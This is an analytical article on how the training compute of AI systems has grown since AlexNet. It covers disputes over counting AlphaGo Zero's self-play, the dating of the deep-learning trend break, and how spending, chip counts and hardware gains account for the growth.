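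The hardware fits this explanation. Silver and colleagues used 64 GPUs for the weight updates. To perform 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations in 40 days, they would have had to average 2.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, close to the 2.8 × 10¹² that OpenAI assumed for one type of GPU in its estimates for other systems. Self-play took much more computation. At the reported 0.4 seconds per move, 29 million games of 200 moves would have occupied about 670 machines for 40 days.

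Epoch AI's entry for AlphaZero has a similar gap. It lists 5,064 processors but only 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. NASv3, a Google program that searched for good network designs, has one-sixth as many processors and 20 times as much compute. The most likely explanation is that AlphaZero's processor count includes the machines that generated its games, while its compute total leaves out the compute they used.

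The self-play estimate of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP is much less certain than the total for the weight updates. AlphaGo Zero shortened some games by resigning when it was clearly losing, and it reused some earlier evaluations. Test games between old and new versions of the network would add only about 4%. OpenAI did not include AlphaGo Zero among its published example calculations, but OpenAI's figure of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to about 90 full searches per game, so it almost certainly includes self-play.

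### Whether generated training data counts

If training compute means all operations in the final training run, AlphaGo Zero's total should include self-play. The program played those games during the run and could not have learned without them. Self-play also did more than supply raw data, because its search produced the moves that the network learned to predict.

The lower figure probably comes from the usual method of counting operations, which suits datasets that exist before training, such as AlexNet's. For AlphaGo Zero, this method counts the positions the network trained on but not the searches that produced them. Epoch AI's published rules do not specify how to count data that a model generates during training, although they include the compute of any pretrained model that a new model builds on.

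Weight updates can reasonably be counted separately from self-play. AlexNet's training compute excludes the work people did to label its images, so counting only updates compares how much computation each network used to learn from its examples. But this count is a poor measure of the resources a project needed. At GPT-3's estimated cost per operation, the updates' 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10,000. Hardware was less efficient in 2017, but not by enough to raise the cost to $35 million. The budgets that Sevilla and colleagues cite as evidence for a separate large-scale trend therefore make sense only if self-play is counted.

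### How the growth rates change

The table compares AlexNet with several later systems. The doubling times are based on the totals and dates in Epoch AI's list. In the last two rows, AlphaGo Zero's total instead comes from OpenAI's ratio and from the self-play calculation above.

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Oct 2016 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 940 | 4.9 months |
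| NASv3 | Nov 2016 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 4,700 | 4.0 months |
| GNMT | Sept 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 14,000 | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, weight updates only | Oct 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1,400 | 5.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's ratio | Oct 2017 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 300,000 | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, self-play at 200 moves a game | Oct 2017 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 | 3.1 months |

Counting only the weight updates would move AlphaGo Zero from OpenAI's trend almost exactly onto the long-run trend of Sevilla and colleagues. It would no longer stand out among 2017 models such as JFT, a Google image model from July that used 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The large-scale group would lose some of the early models that used the most compute, and the 3.7-month doubling time for 2012 to 2017 would probably lengthen.

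Even this lower total is about 200 times what a two-year doubling time would have produced. The dispute over AlphaGo Zero therefore affects the estimate of how fast compute grew after 2012, but growth outpaced Moore's law on either side's figures.

Lyzhov's comparison changes even more depending on whether self-play is counted. With self-play included, at 200 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero used about as much compute as GPT-3, so the record did not grow in the 31 months between them. If only the weight updates are counted, GPT-3 used 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months, as fast as OpenAI's original trend.

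That comparison is misleading too, because GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, would replace AlphaGo Zero as the largest earlier system, with about ten times as much compute. From GNMT to GPT-3, compute doubled every 7.9 months, but most of the growth came at the end. The largest total in Epoch AI's list rose only from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016 to 2.2 × 10²² three years later, then grew 14-fold in just over eight months. By these figures, there was still a slowdown, but it began earlier than Lyzhov thought and was over by the time he wrote.

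### Fast early growth without AlphaGo Zero

GNMT also supports OpenAI's result, since compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT. AlphaGo Zero is therefore not the only evidence of fast growth before 2018. AlexNet was close to the largest model of 2012, so this growth rate does not come from comparing a small early model with a large later one.

However, the estimate for GNMT includes a large guess. OpenAI began with 96 GPUs running for nine days, which gives about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The production version of GNMT used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but made one pass through it instead of ten, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI chose a multiplier in between, about 32, which gives 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is so close that it probably relies on the same reasoning. The doubling time since AlexNet is 4.0 months with a multiplier of 10 and 3.1 months with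 a multiplier of 100. It is 5.4 months with no multiplier, but that ignores the production system's larger dataset.

NASv3 supports a doubling time of about four months, but its total also depends on how training compute is defined. OpenAI's operation count includes the training of 12,800 candidate networks, each of which took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or a third of AlexNet's total. Training compute normally excludes trial runs that help developers choose a design, but NASv3 automated that choice, so its trial runs were part of the program.

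Xception, an ordinary image classifier, has neither problem. OpenAI estimated Xception's training compute from 60 GPUs running for 30 days. The doubling time from AlexNet to Xception is 4.9 months, only slightly shorter than that of the long-run trend. The evidence for growth much faster than that trend between 2012 and 2017 therefore comes mainly from a few systems whose compute estimates depend on a guess or a disputed definition.

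### Reinforcement learning in language models

The same counting problem now affects language models trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. A language model's attempts are written answers, and generating each one takes computation before any training on it begins.

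The size of the omission depends on how much of the generated text the model trains on. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a rule of thumb that Epoch AI uses, training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one. If a model trains once on every token it generates, counting only weight updates leaves out about a quarter of the total computation. If it generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, the count leaves out more than three-quarters. AlphaGo Zero was an extreme case because it evaluated up to 1,600 positions for every move and trained on each resulting position only about once.

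Whether an estimate of training compute includes generation during reinforcement learning can depend on the estimation method, even if no one has chosen a definition. An operation count leaves out generation unless the researcher adds it. An estimate from chip time includes generation if the same chips did that work, but not if separate machines did it. Two laboratories could run the same reinforcement learning and receive very different totals because one reported its hardware and the other reported the size of its model and dataset.

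The main training compute total may leave out some reinforcement learning. DataHub, a site that distributes datasets, describes a March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database with a separate column for post-training compute. It covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide the scoring. If developers move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a trend based only on the main total could appear to slow even if they use more compute overall.

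## When the break happened and whether it is real

Training compute grew several times faster after 2012 than before 2010, whether or not AlphaGo Zero's total includes self-play. That comparison depends on a small number of early models and does not show when growth sped up or how suddenly. There is strong evidence for a lasting change in the growth rate but only weak evidence for its date. The published fits are compatible with a change anywhere from about 2008 to 2012.

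### A bend, a jump or a curve

Growth can depart from a straight line on a logarithmic chart in several ways. If t is a model's publication date and T is the date of the change, the simplest versions are:

- Change of slope: log₁₀(compute) = a + bt before T, and a + bt + c(t − T) after it
- Jump in level: log₁₀(compute) = a + bt before T, and a + bt + d after it
- Gradual curve: log₁₀(compute) = a + bt + ct² throughout

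After a change of slope, models diverge gradually from the old trend. With doubling times of 21.3 months before the change and 5.6 months after it, the ratio of the average model's compute to the old trend about triples each year. The average model would use 3 times as much compute as the old trend implies after one year, 27 times as much after three years and about 57,000 times as much after ten.

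A jump raises compute once by a fixed factor, and growth then continues at the old rate. This would happen if laboratories' budgets rose 100-fold and then stayed at the new level. In a gradual curve, the slope rises slightly every year, so there is no break date T, and the later part of the series shows faster growth than the earlier part wherever a researcher divides it.

A change in growth rate is hard to date because the old and new trends start at the same point and separate gradually. Epoch AI lists five notable models from 2010, and the largest used 154 times as much compute as the smallest. The two trends would take more than four years to differ by that much.

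Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity at the transition to deep learning, only a steeper slope afterwards. Their fitted line for 1952 to 2009 ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and their line for 2010 onwards begins at 1 × 10¹⁵. This fivefold gap is small compared with the scatter of individual models, and the early estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. The gap also explains almost none of the later departure from the old trend, because by early 2022 the later line had reached more than two million times the level that the old trend would have given.

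### The case for 2012 and the case for 2010

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that found the 3.4-month doubling time, divides the series at 2012, the year of AlexNet. It notes that few researchers used GPUs for machine learning before 2012, which made results at the scale shown in its chart difficult to achieve.

Sevilla and colleagues support their preference for 2010 with examples of work that predates AlexNet. Researchers had described the value of GPUs for large-scale machine learning by 2005, and by 2006 they were using GPUs to train convolutional networks, the same type as AlexNet. In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained a network with 100 million parameters on GPUs. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

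Some of these networks also performed very well. In 2010 and 2011, Cireşan's group made large improvements on MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition. A 2010 language model by Mikolov and colleagues beat all competitors on a task based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

The history of speech recognition is another argument for the earlier date. The organisers of a 2009 workshop suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its main difficulties. By 2012, before the ImageNet competition, four leading speech laboratories believed that deep learning would bring major advances. Sevilla and colleagues infer that most speech recognition researchers changed their minds between 2009 and early 2012.

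This is good evidence that deep learning did not begin with AlexNet, but it says less about training compute. A method can spread for several years before anyone spends much more on it. The examples also show that some researchers trained on GPUs, not how many did. Sevilla and colleagues call the practice common by 2010 and OpenAI calls it uncommon before 2012, but neither gives a count. (One of the three examples of early neural networks as large as AlexNet is also misplaced. The face detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001 combined many simple classifiers and was not a neural network.)

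The evidence from the compute estimates is mixed. The table below summarises the notable models in Epoch AI's list for the years around the transition. It uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, so that one very large model does not dominate the result.

| Year | Models | Geometric mean (FLOP) | Largest model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2011 | 5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
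| 2012 | 8 | 9.2 × 10¹⁶ | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2013 | 10 | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2014 | 14 | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |

The averages suggest a break in 2010, since typical compute rose about eightfold in the following year, well before AlexNet. The largest models suggest 2012, since the most compute used to train a single model was about the same in 2011 as in 2010, then grew more than elevenfold in a year. Neither pattern is reliable, because four of the five models from 2011 came from a single laboratory, IDSIA in Switzerland, and the average fell in 2013.

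The largest model of 2012 in these figures was the Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner, a vision model published 80 days before AlexNet. It used about 28% more compute than AlexNet. AlexNet may have led other researchers to train larger networks, but it did not itself raise compute to a new level.

Later writers have used both dates. A summary of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, written by Lennart Heim, one of its co-authors, dates the deep learning era from 2012 in its overview and from between 2010 and 2012 in its main text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the data at 2010. (It gives the earlier doubling time as 1.8 months, an evident misprint, since it goes on to compare the figure with a doubling every two years.)

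### Fits for both dates

Sevilla and colleagues fitted their trends twice, splitting the data first at the start of 2010 and then at the start of 2012, to see how much the date matters.

| Division | Models before | Doubling time before | Models after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3) | 98 | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) |
| 2012 | 26 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0) | 91 | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7) |

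The brackets contain 95% intervals. (The interval for the years before 2010 is slightly wider than the 17 to 29 months in the paper's summary table, probably because the two come from separate rounds of random resampling.)

Moving the dividing date by two years shifts only seven models from one side to the other. Each trend line is still fitted to models spanning at least ten years, so its slope barely changes. The growth rates are therefore reliable even if the date is wrong, but they cannot be used to determine the right date.

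How well the trends fit the data does not settle when the break happened either. With the later dividing date, publication date explains more of the variation in early compute (83% instead of 77%) but less of the variation in later compute (58% instead of 70%).

The levels of the lines are more informative. If the growth rate changed without a sudden jump in compute, the change should lie near the point where the two lines cross. With the data divided at 2010, the lines are a factor of five apart at the start of that year, and the gap shrinks about threefold with each earlier year, so they cross in mid-2008.

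The 2012 division is harder to interpret. According to the paper, the earlier line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the later one starts at 1 × 10¹⁷, about 30 times higher. Some of this gap probably reflects rounding and the months between the last model of 2011 and the first of 2012. A line that doubles every 5.7 months and reaches 6 × 10²² FLOP in February 2022 would have been at about 2 × 10¹⁶ at the start of 2012, only eight times higher than the earlier line. The lines cross in early 2010 if the gap is eightfold, and in mid-2008 if it is the full thirtyfold.

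This rough calculation puts a pure bend, with no jump in level, between 2008 and 2010, which modestly favours the earlier date. It does not exclude 2012, because if the early trend line is too low by a factor of ten, the two lines actually cross about two years later.

### Growth between two chosen models

The choice of start date hardly changes fitted trends, but it heavily affects growth rates calculated from two individual models. The examples below all end with GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023.

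| Starting model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Total increase to GPT-4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward NN, a small vision network | May 2010 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 60 billion× | 6.9× |
| RNN LM, a language model | Sept 2010 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 390 million× | 4.9× |
| AlexNet | Sept 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 45 million× | 5.4× |

The two models from 2010 appeared less than five months apart. Starting with the smaller one raises the estimated growth rate from 4.9 to 6.9 times a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 32 over ten years. Moving the start from the language model to AlexNet, two years later, changes the rate much less. The estimate depends most on how far the starting model lies from the trend of its time.

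The growth rate also depends on which model is chosen as the endpoint. Epoch AI dates Falcon-40B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute, to the same day as GPT-4 but lists its training compute at only 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute grew by a factor of 3.5 a year from AlexNet to Falcon-40B, compared with 5.4 from AlexNet to GPT-4.

A regression is less sensitive because it uses every model in between. If one early model used unusually little compute, the others from the same period limit its effect on the line.

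Published totals differ for the same reason. Heim reports that training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over 12 years, which matches a doubling time of 5.6 months. In an online summary, Sevilla and colleagues give a factor of 10 billion since 2010 and a doubling time of five to six months. Those two figures are inconsistent, because over 12 years a doubling time of six months produces growth by a factor of 17 million, and one of five months produces a factor of 470 million.

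The larger total makes sense as a comparison between a small model and a very large one. In Epoch AI's current list, the largest model published before the paper, Google's FLAN 137B, used 5.7 billion times as much training compute as the smallest model of 2010, or about 10 billion times to the nearest power of ten. This is larger than the 55 million-fold growth in the average because it runs from the bottom of the range in 2010 to the top in 2022.

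The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also reports a ten-billion-fold increase, but for 2010 to 2023. It compares the average notable model of 2010, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, with Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a publicly reported total, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The increase from the largest 2010 model in Epoch AI's list to Inflection-2 is only about 190 million-fold, or a little over fourfold a year, which is close to the fitted trend. Any calculation of how much compute contributed to AI progress since a given year is also sensitive to the starting point.

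### Whether the early data could create a false break

The early record contains only 19 to 26 models over about six decades, depending on where the early period is taken to end, and their compute estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. A few errors could plausibly distort the estimated early growth rate, but not by enough to remove the change.

Training compute must once have grown much more slowly than in the later trend, when it doubled every 5.6 months. Extended backwards from a model that used 10¹⁵ FLOP at the start of 2010, that trend implies that models before late 1986 were trained with less than one operation, but researchers had been training models since the 1950s.

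Tenfold errors make little difference to the growth rate over such a long period. If the fitted line were ten times too high in 1952 and ten times too low in 2009, the combination that understates growth the most, compute would have risen by almost 12 orders of magnitude instead of almost ten. The doubling time would then be just under 18 months instead of 21.3, which is still more than three times the later doubling time. Errors of this size matter much more for the date of the change, as the calculation of the crossing point shows.

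Selection is a more serious problem because it may have changed over time. Sevilla and colleagues considered how a much larger dataset would affect their results. It would include more papers with few citations, which tend to describe experiments that use less compute. If these papers were spread evenly over the years, they would lower the trend without changing its slope, but recent ones are easier to find than old ones. The researchers expect that adding them would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010 and shorten the recent one, increasing the contrast between the periods.

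The opposite bias is also possible. The paper acknowledges that its definition of a notable model favours large, recent systems. According to the paper, this probably lengthens the measured doubling times, but if the preference for large models grew stronger over the years, it would shorten them and exaggerate recent growth.

To create the whole change of slope, however, this preference would have to inflate the typical notable model's compute by another factor of three every year, or about 500,000 over 12 years. It would also have to explain the growth in compute among the largest models. Compute grew by a factor of almost six million from the largest listed model of 2010 to GPT-3 in 2020. At the earlier pace, it would have grown by a factor of about 44. Selection cannot account for the difference unless researchers in 2010 trained a model with about 130,000 times as much compute as any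 on the list.

The kinds of task also changed. Early systems played draughts or learned to recognise simple patterns, while later ones processed large collections of photographs and text. A move into fields that need more compute would raise the average while it was under way, then stop having an effect. It could therefore have contributed to a jump or a temporary acceleration around 2010, but it cannot have produced the sustained growth that followed, because training compute in both vision and language kept doubling every five to six months.

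There is no comparison of growth within each field before and after the break. OpenAI sorted its results into five groups (fundamentals, speech, language, vision and games), but its ten older papers would average only two per group, and it reports a single early doubling time for all of them. Some of the change around 2010 may therefore come from the shift between tasks, but nobody has measured how much.

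### Formal tests for a break

Statisticians have standard methods for deciding whether a trend has changed. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a chosen date:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and n is the number of models. The 2 and the 4 appear because each line has two parameters, a level and a slope. Separate lines always fit at least as well as a single one, but a large F means that they reduce the errors by more than chance would. Because the separate lines need not meet, a jump in level can produce a large F as well as a change in slope.

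The basic test requires a date chosen independently of the data. A researcher who tries every date and keeps the one with the largest F is more likely to get a large value by chance, so the result has to pass a higher threshold.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgement of AI systems and human experts, used such a search to look for a break in the trend of a measure called the compute multiplier. For each model release date with at least three models on either side, it fitted separate lines before and after the date and calculated F. It then placed the break where F was largest, which was 11 December 2025 in 48% of random draws and usually a nearby release in the rest. After the break, the measure doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Fixing the date in advance narrowed the interval to between 2.3 and 4.8 months, because the calculation then ignored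 uncertainty about the break's date.

Sevilla and colleagues also fixed their dates in advance, so their intervals leave out uncertainty about when the break happened. This probably matters little for the growth rates, which are almost the same whether the break is placed in 2010 or 2012. They did not search for the best date, and no one else appears to have published such a search for a series that includes both sides of 2010.

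The published intervals allow a rough substitute. Converted into slopes, they imply that the growth rate rose by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard error of about 0.045, so the increase is about ten times its standard error. That ratio is less exact than it looks because the data include related models and poor early estimates, and the authors chose where to divide the data after seeing it. Even so, a difference this large makes a single exponential trend from 1952 to 2022 very unlikely.

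The model comparison in Epoch AI's 2024 report does not test the break, though it is sometimes relevant to this question. Its data begin in 2010, and its candidate break dates all have at least ten models on each side. The scores below use the Bayesian information criterion. Lower scores are better, and they are comparable only within a column.

| Shape of trend | Notable models | Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero |
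|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,351.9 | 222.4 |
| Bend | 1,358.1 | 201.5 |
| Break with a possible jump | 1,361.3 | 203.2 |
| Ever-steeper curve | 1,354.5 | 261.6 |

For notable models, the best-fitting date for a bend was December 2018, but the interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023, which is too wide to identify a particular date. Among frontier models, a break with a jump scores almost as well as the bend around 2018. If a bend and a jump are this hard to tell apart in recent data, they are unlikely to be distinguishable in the sparse data from around 2010.

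Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, examined models close to the compute record. Epoch AI reports that he found that a bent line fit better than a straight one, by 32 points on the same criterion. His result also concerns a slowdown after about 2017, not the earlier acceleration.

A proper test should now be possible, because Epoch AI's database has many more early entries than the 2022 paper used, although not all of them have compute estimates. *AI scaling* reports that the database covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 onwards.

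Such a test would need to include a gradual curve, because Epoch AI suggests that the difference in growth before and after 2010 might reflect smooth acceleration. Indefinite acceleration is hard to reconcile with the later data, because the doubling time did not keep shortening after 2010, and for frontier models the ever-steeper curve had by far the worst score. A temporary acceleration is much more plausible. Growth could have sped up over several years, as different fields adopted deep learning at different times, and then settled at the new rate. With only five notable models in 2010 and five in 2011, this would look almost the same as a sudden bend.

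## Where the additional compute came from

Most of the extra compute after 2010 came from higher spending on individual training runs, which paid for more chips running for longer. Chips improved at about the same pace as before. GPUs and new training methods mattered mainly because they let developers use far more hardware to train a single model.

### Two ways to break down the growth

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

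training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × training time × utilisation

It is also the product of two others:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Spending here means the cost of using the hardware during the run, as if the developer had rented it. A run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, so spending covers both training time and the number of chips. Growth rates multiply, so if a developer doubles its chips in a year and each chip is 50% faster, its training compute triples.

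OpenAI's hardware estimates for AlexNet and for Xception, the Google image classifier, show the first equation at work.

| Factor | AlexNet, 2012 | Xception, 2016 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 2 | 60 | 30× |
| Peak speed per GPU (FLOP/s) | 1.58 × 10¹² | 8.5 × 10¹² | 5.4× |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 30 days | 5.5× |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 33% | 33% | none |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 880× |

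On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of GPUs accounts for half of the increase, while faster GPUs and longer training each account for a quarter.

### Why better chips were not enough

Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). It also cites an estimate that the performance per dollar of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that most researchers used before GPUs, has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which is a doubling every 2.3 years. Computation therefore got cheaper at almost the same rate before and after the break.

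Dividing the growth of training compute by the growth of performance per dollar gives a rough estimate of how fast spending must have risen.

| Growth per year | Before 2010 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.5× | 4.4× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Remainder: spending, including longer runs | 1.1× | 3.3× |

How much of the growth before 2010 came from something other than cheaper computation is uncertain. A doubling time of 17 to 29 months for training compute is consistent with anything from flat spending to spending growth of about 20% a year. In the later period, the growth that cheaper computation doesn't explain is far larger. Over ten years, cheaper computation would multiply training compute by about 17, and the remaining growth would multiply it by about 160,000.

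Other estimates of hardware progress don't change this result much. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for 26 GPUs common in machine learning, though it suspects that this was partly because laboratories chose better GPUs over time. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* gives a slower rate, with the lowest price for a given speed falling by about 17% a year. Even Huang's law, the claim by NVIDIA's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, would leave growth of 2.3 times a year that better hardware doesn't account for.

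These figures mostly compare chips at 32-bit precision, so they miss the gains from computing at lower precision. Many newer chips have tensor cores, units built for multiplying matrices, which work much faster on numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined 47 chips used for machine learning and found that 16-bit tensor operations were about eight times as fast, on average, as 32-bit operations on the same chip. That speedup equals roughly seven years of ordinary improvement, but a developer gets it only once, when switching formats.

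Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, include tensor operations and leave out consumer graphics cards. In their data, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit speed every 1.67 years. These chips improved faster than those in Epoch AI's data, but their release prices also doubled about every five years. Together, these rates imply that performance per dollar doubled about every 2 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits.

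### From a few GPUs to thousands

Moving from CPUs to GPUs gave each laboratory a one-time gain, after which its hardware improved only at the usual pace. If the move multiplied training compute by 100, it would account for about four years of growth above the old trend, but the faster growth has lasted about 15 years. Because laboratories switched at different times, the gain could have steepened the average trend for several years, but not for the full 15 years.

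The number of chips in each run, by contrast, kept growing. In OpenAI's account, few researchers used GPUs before 2012, and most large results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight because the infrastructure for training on many was uncommon. From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100 GPUs. The upper end of the compute range rose 100-fold between those two periods. The maximum number of GPUs rose 12.5-fold and their top speed fivefold, which together explain about 60-fold. Longer runs or better utilisation must have supplied the rest. (Some of the gain in speed depends on what counts as one GPU. OpenAI treats the K80 as a single unit, but Del Sozzo and colleagues list it among boards with more than one processor die.)

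At that stage, extra GPUs brought diminishing returns. In data parallelism, each GPU processes different examples, and the GPUs combine their results before every update to the model's parameters. More GPUs mean more examples per update, and beyond some point the additional examples barely improve the update.

OpenAI credits several advances in 2016 and 2017 with raising the limit on how many chips a training run could use. Researchers learned to train with much larger batches of examples. Architecture search, used for NASv3, and expert iteration, used for AlphaGo Zero, split the work into parts that many chips could run separately. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

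Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares NASv3's 800 GPUs with the 16,384 NVIDIA H100s that Meta used to train its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Peak speed per chip grew even more, about 240-fold, if the H100 is rated at 16 bits and NASv3's GPUs at OpenAI's figure. The H100's faster 16-bit operations account for roughly a factor of 15 in that increase. The comparison understates the usual growth in chip numbers, because architecture search let NASv3 use exceptionally many GPUs for its time.

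### What training runs cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates the cost of 124 final training runs. On its fitted line, the cost of a typical run rose from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. But the study calculated most costs by dividing each model's compute by the average GPU's performance per dollar, so its growth rate is largely the same quantity as the remainder in the table above. As a check, the study also estimated costs for 48 systems based on the specific NVIDIA GPUs that trained them, which gave a slightly lower growth rate of 2.8 times a year.

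*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it uses hardware prices and data on individual training runs. For each frontier model in their sample, Cottier and colleagues added the cost of electricity to the value that the chips, servers and networking equipment lost during training. They repeated the analysis with cloud rental prices and with the full purchase price of the hardware.

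| Estimate | Models | Growth in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all systems, 2009–2022 | 124 | 3.1× | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 25 | 1.6× | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Cottier and colleagues, hardware use and energy, since 2016 | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cottier and colleagues, cloud rental prices | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.1 |
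| Cottier and colleagues, purchase of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1 to 3.0 |

The low rate for large-scale systems is the least reliable, because the high early estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero distort this trend too.

TPUs are a weak point in the 2024 study because Google did not sell them, so the researchers had to estimate what they cost. The estimate affects how much of the growth in compute can be explained by higher spending. Frontier compute grew about 4.2 times a year from 2018 to 2024. If costs grew 2.4 times a year, each dollar must have bought about 1.75 times as much compute as the year before, a larger gain than GPU prices alone would suggest. Lower-precision arithmetic probably explains part of the difference. If costs grew 3.0 times a year, the gain per dollar was 1.4 times, close to the usual pace. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 60% of the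 growth in compute in the first case and about 75% in the second.

These costs cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, but that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. They estimate that a whole project, including experiments, uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. In the four projects they examined most closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost.

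### The division since 2018

Epoch AI has also measured the factors in the first equation directly for the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The shares below are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |
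| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |

The three growth rates multiply to a factor of 3.6 a year, lower than the 4.2 for training compute, because different models lack data on different factors. Among models with data on all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation may also have contributed a little. It grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with estimates, but Epoch AI left it out because that was too few models.

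More chips and longer training together account for almost three-quarters of the growth. The breakdown depends somewhat on the sample. Starting the sample in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6 times a year, and limiting it to the five largest models raises the share from extra chips to 48%.

Spending plays a similar or larger role in more recent figures. Epoch AI's dashboard reports that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year and frontier compute by a factor of five, which implies that compute per dollar is improving by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis of chip sales found a similar rate, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

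### Technical change or willingness to pay

Higher spending accounts for most of the break, but the initial cause was more technical, because early training runs were so cheap that budgets can't have been the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run cost about $10,000 for Xception and about $200,000 for GNMT, Google's translation system. A laboratory that had been spending a few dollars per run could increase its compute a thousandfold without a large budget, but it needed a reason to expect better results and a way to make many chips work on one model.

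Money became a more serious constraint as costs reached millions of dollars. OpenAI judged in 2018 that custom hardware had contributed to the trend, but that the main drivers were new ways to use more chips in parallel and researchers' willingness to pay for them. Larger budgets paid for the extra chips, and parallel training methods let one model use them, so neither would have been enough alone. The shares in the tables therefore measure developers' purchases rather than the reasons for them.

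### How long the faster growth can last

Spending on training cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI projected in 2022 that compute could keep doubling every six months for another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how fast computation became cheaper. It gave the 8-year period, ending around 2030, a weight of 75%. Once this rapid growth ended, compute would again grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law.

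The 2023 Epoch AI cost study estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US economic output in 2021. Simple extrapolation gave 2032. The study's preferred forecast, which assumed that spending growth would slow to 1.6 times a year, gave 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. If costs instead grow from GPT-4's $40 million, they reach $233 billion in early 2033 at 2.4 times a year, or in early 2030 at 3.5 times a year. The cost of buying the hardware would reach that level in about 2029 at the growth rate Cottier and colleagues measured, although a developer can reuse the hardware for other work.

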